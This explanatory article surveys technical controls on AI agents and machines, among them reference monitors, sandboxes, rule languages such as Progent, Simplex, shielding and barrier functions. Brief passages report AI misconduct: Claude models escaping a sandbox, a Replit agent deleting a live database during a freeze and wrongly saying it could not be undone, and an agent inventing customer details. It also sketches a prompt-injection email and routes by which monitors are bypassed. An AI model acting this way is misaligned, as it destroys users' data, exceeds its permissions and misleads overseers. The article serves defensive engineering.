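# Technical controls on AI systems: how programmed rules, sandboxes and formal proofs work, and how they fail

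## What is a technical control, and what does it need in order to work?

A technical control is a limit on an AI system that people set before the system acts and that software, hardware or mathematics enforces. A simple example is a programmed rule that stops an infusion pump from exceeding a dose. Another is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact. A third is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a mathematical model of a system meets its specification. Engineers relied on such limits long before current AI. The spread of agents, AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, has created new uses for these limits, because an agent's error can delete a file or empty an account.

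### Control and oversight

Laws and standards for AI often require "oversight" and "control" without distinguishing between them. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews how the management and AI literatures use the two words and proposes a distinction. Control acts before or during operation, by technical or managerial means, to prevent failure. Oversight either happens after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid future ones. A program that rejects a fraudulent transfer before any money moves is a control, while a bank that reverses the transfer the next day is exercising oversight. Prevention always requires control, even when testers attack a system before its release, because any flaw they find remains until someone fixes it or limits the system.

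AI companies organise their own work in a similar way. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) first describes which folders and network destinations its coding agent, Codex, can access, then writes that "control is only half the job" and discusses logs and audits.

Some machines, such as Manheim and Homewood's example of a car's fuel injector, work too fast for a person to supervise. Engineers set the injector's limits in advance and a program enforces them. This is possible because the engineers can write down every relevant part and every situation in which the limits must apply.

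Their table of control mechanisms gives human control, such as an operator who approves each step, a row of its own. The row for technical control lists programmed constraints, rule-based limits, sandboxes, control systems and formal verification, and names three enabling conditions:

- A fully specified environment: the designers have described everything around the system that bears on the limit.
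- A provable world model: they have a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions, and can prove claims from it.
- Sufficient observability: the sensors or logs report enough to work out the state that matters.

The same row names three kinds of failure:

- Specification gaps: the specification, the exact statement of what the system may or may not do, differs from what its authors meant or needed.
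- Control system failures: the specification is right, but the mechanism that enforces it breaks, or reacts more slowly than the harm arrives.
- Adversarial bypass: someone or something reaches a forbidden effect by a route that the control does not cover or fails to stop.

Manheim and Homewood offer these entries as a starting point for people documenting a particular system, not as a complete list. They consider it impossible to design controls that limit failures if the context changes or if nothing bounds what the system can do. In one of their cases, a driverless car's fallback is to pull over and wait for instructions. This works only if someone is there to notice the problem, so the fallback loses its value once the operator uses the same car, with the same program, for deliveries with nobody inside.

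The subject of a limit determines how much of the environment its designers must describe. They need an accurate description of how an operating system handles files to write a rule against writing outside one folder, but a rule against harming customers would require a description of the customers.

### A coding assistant and its limits

A coding assistant might be allowed to edit one project folder and install packages, which are ready-made software published by other programmers. Commercial products have similar limits. When the sandbox is on, Anthropic's Claude Code can't modify files outside the working directory, and its network traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination. OpenAI's Codex has no network access by default when it works locally, so the user has to grant access before it can download packages.

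A specification for the assistant could allow it to read and write files in the project folder and install packages from one named registry, and forbid everything else. This makes the specification an allowlist, a list of permitted items with everything else refused. It has a specification gap, because the people who wrote it want a working project, but the assistant could delete every file in the folder without breaking the rules.

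The assistant acts through an action interface, the list of actions it can request and their permitted arguments: read a file at a given path, write a file at a given path, install a named package. Every action must pass through a reference monitor, a component that allows or refuses it before it takes effect. When the assistant requests a write, the monitor compares the path with the project folder. *AgentBouncer* (2026) presents a monitor for coding agents that intercepts each system call, a program's request to the core of the operating system, before the core carries it out. A refused operation therefore never takes effect, whereas a tool that watches events and reacts can only respond to damage already under way.

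*Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor that must give an immediate yes-or-no answer can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad event never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite step. One example is the rule "Never write outside the folder." Such a monitor can't enforce "Finish the task eventually," because it can't establish at any particular step that the assistant will never finish.

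The guarantee also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct. For the coding assistant, this includes the operating system, the processor and, unless someone has verified it, the monitor's own code. *Agenra* (2026) combines a language for writing agent policies with a formally verified core, but its guarantees still assume that tools have only the effects they declare, that the agent cannot alter the policy, and that every relevant action passes through a checkpoint the model includes. The monitor also cannot enforce a requirement that the policy omits.

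Installing a software package can bypass a monitor, because the installation can run code that the package's publisher wrote. A monitor that examines only the assistant's own requests records one permitted installation and none of the file changes that the package's code then makes. It relies on the assumption that every effect first appears as a request, which is false here. *Kairos* raises this objection to monitors placed where an agent calls its tools, since they detect only the actions the agent declares. It puts its own monitor at the boundary of the isolated environment, which all input and output must cross.

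Limits can depend on one another too. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that file limits and network limits each fail without the other, because an agent with open network access could send out secret files, and an agent with open file access could change the system to regain network access. Permitted destinations also carry risk. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) recommends treating each entry on a network allowlist as a grant of capability, because it gives the agent every function it can reach through that address.

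### Anderson's three requirements

The reference monitor dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and commissioned a panel of specialists. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents the panel's conclusions. The panel planned for a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write and run any program. Manufacturers had designed for honest users, so their controls guarded against accidents and errors but offered little resistance to attack.

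Anderson's remedy was to check every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of authorised references. The list forms a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and entries such as "read" or "write" where the two meet. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

- It must always be invoked. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
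- It must be tamperproof, since anyone who can alter the mechanism can make it approve anything.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

The report applied these tests to a machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a simple form of reference monitoring. To read or write data on a device, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and teams of testers had repeatedly broken into it. Such teams can find flaws, but Anderson put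 little faith in them as a source of assurance, because a failed break-in does not show that a system is secure.

For a technical control to work, the system must be able to identify each user, guards and locks must protect the equipment, the communication lines must be secure and the hardware must work.

Designers of agent monitors still use the three requirements as a checklist. *Causality Laundering* (2026) compares its monitor, ARM, with each one. It claims that ARM is the only route from the model to its tools, runs in a separate process whose rules the agent cannot change, and decides through four layers of fixed logic that people can analyse separately. The first claim is false if an administrator leaves a second route open. The size requirement is harder to meet when the monitor contains a language model. *AgentBouncer* settles routine cases with a fixed profile and passes the rest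 to a language model, which judges whether the access is necessary and safe. The language model can handle situations nobody listed in advance, but no one can test it exhaustively.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Access checks do not control what a program does with information it is allowed to read. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program owned by someone else that needs the data to do its job. If the service does the job badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, but if it passes the data to its owner, there will generally be no sign. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller.

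Forbidding a program to call any other program is enough to confine it. Lampson called this total isolation and rejected it as impractical, because even ordinary input and output involve the supervisor, the core of the operating system. His weaker rule lets a confined program call other programs as long as each of them is confined or trusted. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it, and that trust is justified only if the supervisor blocks every path by which data could escape.

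Lampson sorted the paths for leaking data into three groups. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the service can write and an outsider can later read. Legitimate channels carry information that the service has to send anyway. His example is the bill, whose amount could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information, such as the service's effect on the speed of the machine, which other programs can observe. In principle, the customer can specify what goes into the legitimate and covert channels and the supervisor can enforce it, if necessary by slowing the service down. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and cap its rate. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

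The coding assistant poses the same problem. It has to read the project to be useful, and each package request is what Lampson calls a legitimate channel, because the assistant chooses what to request and a computer elsewhere receives the request. Closing that channel would also stop the assistant from installing packages.

### How a control differs from good training

Developers also train models to decline harmful requests and to stay within their instructions. Anthropic says that this training, the written instructions a model receives and the classifiers that screen its behaviour shape what an agent tends to do, but not what it is able to do. On a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads, Anthropic reports that the attackers' success rate against its model Claude Opus 4.7 was about 0.1% for a single attempt, but around 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted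 to the model's responses. A limit on the environment restricts what the agent is able to do. If a password never enters the sandbox, the agent inside cannot leak it, even if a careless user, an attacker or its own search for a shortcut leads it to try.

The last of these is a practical concern. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions nobody thought to write down. Asking a person to approve each step has not solved this problem, because Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as requests accumulated.

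Manheim and Homewood use "control" more broadly, counting safety training and a model's standing instructions as controls set in advance. A user who retrains a model to remove its refusals has therefore circumvented a control in their sense. This definition is reasonable for people who have to document every safeguard, but it groups together safeguards that fail differently. A trained tendency can fail without a fault in any mechanism, whereas a folder limit fails only if the specification, the enforcement or the trusted base is at fault.

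### Bostrom on the limits of limiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about AI far more capable than people. He separated capability control, which restricts what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which influences what it wants to do, as described in EA Forum's *Motivation selection method*. Capability control is broader than technical control. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, it covers "boxing" an AI to minimise its contact with the world, giving it incentives to cooperate, limiting its abilities or information, and setting tripwires that shut it down when it crosses a boundary. Boxing also faces Lampson's difficulty, because an AI has to interact with the world to be useful and small interactions are hard to eliminate.

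Bostrom regarded these controls as a short-term measure. *Superintelligence 20* summarises his view that people will at some point want to select the motivations of AIs, so limits on capability can only supplement alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that fit what people want. The notes to *Superintelligence 13* add that someone less careful may build an unconstrained system that overtakes the constrained one. They also allow that this view may be too pessimistic, because a well-controlled AI might be almost as useful as an aligned one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

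## How do programmed rules restrict what an AI agent may do?

Programmed rules limit an agent one action at a time. Suppose that a shop runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders, read customer files, issue refunds and send messages. When a customer asks for her money back, the language model at the centre of the agent cannot pay her directly. It writes a request that names a tool and fills in the arguments, such as a refund of $30 on order 4471, and ordinary software carries the request out. A rule takes effect between the request and its execution:

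1. The model proposes an action.
2. The monitor reads the type of action, its arguments and, where a rule depends on it, the record of what the agent has already done.
3. The monitor compares these with the rules, then allows the action, refuses it or asks a person to decide.
4. The model receives either the result or the reason for the refusal, and proposes its next action.

If the rules are fixed comparisons, the model's reasoning doesn't affect whether an action is allowed. A customer may talk the model into proposing a $3,000 refund, but a rule that limits refunds to $100 will still block it.

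### Rules that exist only in a prompt

Many rules appear only in the prompt, the text that gives the model its instructions, so no monitor enforces them and the model has to apply them itself. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, relied on such a rule in July 2025 while testing Replit, whose AI agent builds software from plain-language requests. He had instructed the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The agent deleted his company's live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that a "code and action freeze" was in force at the time.

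The agent still had a working connection to the database and a command that could delete it, so the freeze lasted only as long as the model complied. An enforced freeze would have removed one of these. A monitor could refuse every request to change the live database until a person lifts the freeze, or an administrator could withdraw the agent's password. Either would protect the data even if the model proposed deleting it. According to *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, on the website Geeks Around Globe, Replit's fixes included separating databases. If an agent works on a separate copy, its mistakes cannot reach the live data.

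The agent also told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that reverses database changes too.

### What rules can check

The simplest rule is an allowlist of the tools the shop's agent needs. An allowlist that permits refunds also permits absurd ones, so designers add argument checks, such as requiring that a refund not exceed $100 and that it go back to the card used for the purchase. But fifty refunds of $100 would each pass those checks. A spending limit keeps a running total and blocks any refund that would take the day's total above, say, $500. A rate limit caps the number of actions instead of the amount of money, for example at ten messages an hour.

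To enforce spending and rate limits, the monitor must keep a record of earlier actions, and it can use that record to enforce rules about the sequence of actions too. The shop may want the agent to confirm a customer's identity before changing an order, or to send no messages after reading a customer file. Such rules are still unusual. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) observes that the defences shipped with agents mostly check one call or one prompt at a time.

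### Schneider's theorem

A monitor sees a single run of the agent, and only as far as that run has gone. The computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what follows from this. He considered every mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts the program when it is about to break a policy, a class that includes firewalls and reference monitors. Such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

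- It judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs the program might have had.
- Once a partial run breaks the policy, no continuation can repair it. The monitor can't see the future, and the run might end there.
- Any run that breaks the policy does so within a finite number of steps. In symbols, if P(σ) means that run σ is acceptable and σ[..i] stands for its first i steps, then whenever P(σ) is false, P(σ[..i]) is already false for some i.

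Any policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so these monitors can enforce only safety properties. The policy "deliver what the customer has paid for" fails the second condition, because a run in which she has paid and received nothing is unacceptable if it ends there but acceptable if delivery follows. After a payment, a monitor can block every action by the seller except delivery, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting.

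The converse of the theorem is false, because these monitors cannot enforce some safety properties. "No user waits more than 60 seconds for access" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Schneider noted that a limit counted in execution steps instead of seconds would be enforceable. Monitors with more power than he assumed, which can insert actions or hold them back, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

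### A two-state rule at work

Schneider described enforceable policies as automata, machines that move between states as actions arrive. If the automaton has no move for an action from its current state, the monitor refuses the action. One of his examples forbids sending a message after reading a file, which the shop could adapt as "no network message after reading a customer file".

This automaton has two states. In the state "no file read" it accepts every action, and reading a customer file moves it to the state "file read". There it accepts everything except a network message, and no action leads back. A short run looks like this:

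| Proposed action | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send "We have received your request" | No file read | Allow | No file read |
| Look up the shop's opening hours | No file read | Allow | No file read |
| Read the customer's file | No file read | Allow | File read |
| Add a note to the order | File read | Allow | File read |
| Send "We open at nine tomorrow" | File read | Refuse | File read |

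The monitor refuses the last message even though it contains nothing from the file. The shop wants to keep customer data from leaving, and whether a message leaks data depends on whether it would have been different if the file had been different. Checking this requires comparing several runs, so the policy the shop actually wants fails Schneider's first condition. Monitors meant to stop leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless runs. Designs that track where each piece of data came from can be more selective.

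Over-blocking of this kind is common. *Formal Runtime Verification* tested history rules on recorded agent runs, including 36,700 from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites that paper's finding that the generic rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs.

The same automaton can also block too little. Schneider stressed that the rule works only if "send" covers every way of sending a message, including those deep in the system. If adding a note to an order also emails a copy to a supplier, the fourth action in the table broke the shop's rule and the monitor allowed it.

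A monitor can refuse more actions than an enforceable policy requires and still comply with it. Even one that refuses every action would comply, so designers also have to measure how much useful work the agent can still do.

### AgentSpec, Progent and VeriGuard

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, a money transfer triggers the rule, the check finds that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, run an action prepared in advance, or make the model re-examine its plan, in which case the model again decides what to do.

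The first test gave 750 risky instructions, in 25 categories, to an agent that writes and runs code. The paper reports that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe executions. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. In two categories the rules flagged none of 58 attempts, but the code in those attempts did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 91% of attempts. People who inspected the flagged code judged 58 of the 333 cases harmless and let them through.

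With the rules in place, simulated household robots completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories. Without them, the completion rate had been as high as 78.57%, for breaking and dropping things. The share of safe tasks completed also fell, from 58.62% to 54.26%. A driving system with rules in place obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. Each rule check took one to three milliseconds, while a typical run took 10 to 25 seconds.

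Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks. The results therefore show that the language can express rules against known hazards and enforce them with little overhead, but they are much weaker evidence about hazards that nobody has described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, the rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One of its rules for the robots banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

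Rules also have to change with the task. For example, an agent needs permission to send email if its task is to answer messages, but not if it is only summarising them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a policy for each task and revise it as the agent learns more. The policy lists which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. A fixed procedure checks each call, applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules, and refuses any call that matches no rule.

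Letting a model revise the policy is dangerous because the model also reads material that an attacker may have written. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the policy permits only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary to a chat service, so the policy must permit those actions too. If one of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the model might be deceived into proposing a policy that permits this.

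Progent therefore passes every revision to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver checks whether the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed. If so, Progent applies the revision automatically. It treats any other revision as an expansion that needs approval, so the set of permitted calls cannot grow between approvals. Either a person decides on each expansion, or a setting accepts or rejects them all.

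On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as good at their tasks. In these tests, Shi and colleagues set the approver to accept every expansion, to simulate a careless user, so the figures reflect how well the language model writes policies more than the solver's guarantee. The first policy alone brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero, and only 6% of revisions were expansions.

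Progent does not stop attacks that use only permitted calls, such as persuading an agent to prefer one seller's product among several valid choices. It also does not block harmful text in the agent's answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, which people easily get wrong, and that hostile tool results could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver prevents this loosening only if the approver rejects expansions that should not be allowed.

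*VeriGuard* (2025), from Google, tries to catch errors in the policy before the agent starts. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, the system first generates a policy and proves that it meets a formal specification, then uses that policy to monitor the agent as it works. This requires a finite policy that someone can state in advance, and any mistake in translating the original requirement into formal language carries over into the proof.

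### Blocked actions and finished tasks

Dantas and colleagues also asked whether blocking unsafe actions makes whole tasks safe. One of their more encouraging cases is ProbGuard, a monitor that estimates from recorded runs how likely the agent's current situation is to end in a violation. It cut household agents' unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, obtained a much worse result on tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Their agents handled 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, with three runs of each. One version of the agent acted directly. Another had a verifier, the same language model with a different prompt, which compared each proposed action with the company's policy and could send it back for revision up to three times. The verifier intercepted as many as 94.1% of the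 forbidden proposals, a figure that comes from the model GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. Very few tasks, however, ended both correctly and without a violation:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
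| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without the verifier, so blocking did not cause the poor result. Blocking also failed to improve it, largely because the agent invented customer details. In one retail run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to identify himself, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task. Its prompt had told it not to guess and to ask for any customer number it needed, but the agent broke this rule, as happened with Lemkin's freeze.

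The verifier could not easily catch this violation because it was instructed to approve every look-up of a customer's identity, on the grounds that the agent has to obtain the identity somehow. For GPT-OSS-20B, 93.7% of retail episodes contained invented or unsupported details. That is hard to reconcile with an interception rate of 94.1% unless the rate excludes the look-ups that the verifier approved.

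Dantas and colleagues instead explain the result by saying that the monitor also blocks the invented details, and the agent keeps trying new ones. The verifier's instructions and the John Doe case don't fit this explanation well.

The agents also recovered badly from refusals. After nearly 85% of interventions they found no permitted alternative and either repeated themselves or stalled. Allowing longer conversations barely helped. The versions with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as the basic agent. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the verifier tax.

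To fix this, they propose a history-dependent rule that refuses any identifier that does not appear in the results of earlier tool calls. Ordinary code can check this without a language model's judgement. Another option is to help the agent find a permitted action instead of only refusing the forbidden one. Dantas and colleagues report that a system called Agent-C does this while the model is still writing its request. With OpenAI's GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

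Further research could change all these figures considerably. Dantas and colleagues rated the field's nine main claims on GRADE, a scale for the certainty of evidence, and gave seven of them the lowest grade, Very Low, meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially. The verifier-tax result is among the seven because it comes from a single study, which covered one narrow setting and tested two small models, with about 9 and 20 billion parameters. The evidence for ProbGuard and for perfect compliance in systems such as Agent-C received the same grade.

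## How do control systems keep machines steered by AI within safe limits?

When a control system for a machine blocks an unsafe command, it has to supply a safe one in its place, early enough for it to work. Blocking a command is enough to stop a refund, but a moving car will keep moving. Such systems run in a loop, often hundreds of times a second. Sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position and speed, a controller computes a command, and motors or brakes carry it out.

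If the controller is a neural network, engineers can rarely prove that all its commands are safe. Researchers have proved properties of some small networks, including ones for aircraft collision avoidance, but complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is still infeasible, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). The paper recommends enforcing limits during operation to complement proofs and tests. Simplex, shielding and control barrier functions do this by restricting what the network's commands can do to the machine, without verifying the network itself.

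### Simplex: a simple controller that can take over

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha later explained the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, using the task of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that is too complex to verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then check that its output is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the check fails or the fast program runs late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

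It may be impossible to tell whether a command steering a machine is correct, so Simplex makes the easier check of whether a simple, verified controller could still stabilise the machine after the command. If the command might put the machine beyond recovery, the monitor rejects it and the simple controller takes over. Otherwise the complex controller stays in charge. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated control software and a second controller based on the 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. While the sophisticated software is flying the aircraft, it should stay within conditions that the second controller can handle.

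According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex part do not corrupt the simple controller or the software that switches between the two, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a neural network that balances a pole on a rotating arm. The network ran on Linux and had no direct access to the motor. An isolated part of the same computer ran the backup controller and a monitor. Every two milliseconds, the monitor checked that the network's commands were arriving on time and that the backup could still restore the pole's balance. For the second check, it combined the angles and speeds of the arm and pole into an instability index. A value below 1 meant the backup could restore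 balance. If the index reached 1, the backup took over, and the network regained control only once the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. When the researchers gave the system a strong push, the network drove it towards instability and the backup recovered it.

This monitor checked the pole's current state, whereas Sha's design considers the state that the next command would produce. In principle, one bad command could carry the pole beyond recovery between two checks. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead. They left out this prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also simulated states along the edge of that region while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The backup recovered from every state tested,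 though they note that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

A cautious estimate of which states a backup controller can recover from makes the backup take over when it doesn't need to. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, address this for mobile robots by using several trusted controllers and working out, as the robot moves, which states they can recover from in the current context. The robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults and when a network trained by imitation steered it.

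A second neural network would be a poor backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicated learned components can share faults, and that Simplex reduces this risk by pairing different kinds of controller.

### Shielding a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It may try dangerous actions along the way, so it needs protection during training as well as afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield, a program that computes in advance which actions could lead to a safety violation.

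One of the paper's examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An agent controls the inlet valve and learns to save heating energy. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because in the worst case the next three seconds add 6 litres and none flows out. A rule that closed the valve at 99 litres could act too late if the valve had only just opened.

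A program finds such limits by treating the problem as a game. One player controls the valve, and the other chooses any flow that the description of the tank allows. The game has 602 states, and the program finds every one from which the first player can keep the tank safe forever. The shield then blocks any action that might leave this set. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation under the description it was given.

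Engineers can put the shield before the agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. A shield that corrects choices has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself.

In a simulated driving task, the unshielded agent was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations of two rules about when a submarine may surface, without changing the agent's score. However, the shield had the advantage of reading the game's internal state directly, while the agent saw only the screen. A real machine has to get that information from sensors.

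The description of the environment also has to cover everything that can happen. If a pressure surge sent 3 litres a second into the tank, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The shield would not prevent this, because any departure from the description counts as a win for the controller in the game, and from then on the shield forbids no action.

Newer shields often work with probabilities. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents had to cross a simulated floor where they could slip into lava. The shield blocked actions whose risk exceeded a threshold of 1% or 0.1%. The shielded agents committed only a few safety violations, while the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training.

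*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a shielding method that learns its model of the environment from data. On a standard balancing task, the agent was safe in every run, against a guaranteed probability of 98%. A simulated hopping robot also stayed perfectly safe, but the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller was always in control. The paper concludes that practical performance depends critically on how good the backup controller is and how large a region it can keep safe.

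### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the AI's controller when danger approaches. A control barrier function instead allows a filter to adjust individual commands by as little as possible. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the method. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state x that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

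rate of change of h(x) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. In other words, the machine may approach the boundary, but it has to do so more slowly the closer it gets.

Suppose a robot can set its speed instantly and must not hit a wall. Let h be its distance from the wall in metres, and let α(h) be half of h. The robot may then approach at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 metres away, at up to 1 m/s when it is 2 metres away, and not at all once it touches the wall. If the AI's command is 3 m/s at 2 metres, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s, the nearest value that satisfies the condition. The filter does not change a command of 0.5 m/s at that distance.

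Ames and colleagues show that, under mild mathematical conditions, a machine that starts in the safe region and satisfies the inequality never leaves it. If noise or errors in the model push it out anyway, h becomes negative and the inequality forces the machine back. The calculation still requires a model of how the machine responds to commands, and it must account for the limits of the motors. A car cannot change its speed instantly, so a barrier function based on distance alone could require more braking than the car can deliver.

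Recent work uses barrier functions with machines that are hard to model. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) learned one for a robot arm and tested it on hardware as a filter for the arm's movements. In one test, the arm without the filter always lifted a bag and spilled its contents. In another, the filter removed unsafe movements from the commands of a network that controlled the arm using camera images. But from one of the three starting positions, the filter sometimes pushed the arm into situations unlike those in the network's training, and the network completed the task less often.

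*CBF-RL* (2025) applied a filter and extra safety rewards while training a humanoid robot to climb stairs, and reports that the robot still behaved safely after the filter was removed. Removing the filter saves computation, but the robot's safety then depends on a learned tendency, and nothing blocks an unsafe command.

### Does the guarantee survive a change of AI?

All three designs are meant to let developers replace the AI without repeating the safety argument. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked out when this is possible and found that a common kind of check prevents it.

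Suppose a gate tests each command separately and has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an unsafe one. Many AI systems propose another command after a refusal, which gives the gate another chance to make a mistake. If all the proposals are unsafe and the errors are independent, the probability that the gate accepts at least one of k proposals is 1 − 0.95^k. That is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50, even though the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. The increase is smaller if the gate tends to make the same mistake each time.

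To fix this, the gate can calculate a set of permitted commands and limit the probability that the set contains any unsafe one. That limit holds whichever command the AI picks and however many it tries. Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of a violation during a run is at most the sum of these risks over all steps, plus the risk that the original safety case for the fallback is wrong. The bound holds even for a hostile AI, provided that it has no other route to the motors. A barrier function defines a set of this kind, so its guarantee also holds under repeated attempts if the model is correct and the sensors reveal the full state.

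### Observability and controllability

In 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined mathematically what a control system needs from its sensors and motors. A system is observable if engineers can work out its state from its sensor readings over time, together with the commands it received. It is controllable if commands can move it from any state to any other in finite time. Manheim and Homewood cite this work in arguing that control depends on a known system and sufficient feedback.

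An example is a cart that rolls along a straight track at constant speed. Its state is its position p and speed s. Each second, the position increases by s and the speed stays the same, so the matrix A that turns one state into the next has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

Observability depends on the sensor, which is written as a row C. The observability matrix stacks C on top of CA, which describes the reading one second later. The matrix's rank, the number of independent rows, shows how much of the state can be recovered from the readings. The cart's state has two parts, so a rank of 2 is enough to recover all of it.

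| Sensor | C | CA | Rank | What the readings reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | Position and speed |
| Speed | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | Speed only |

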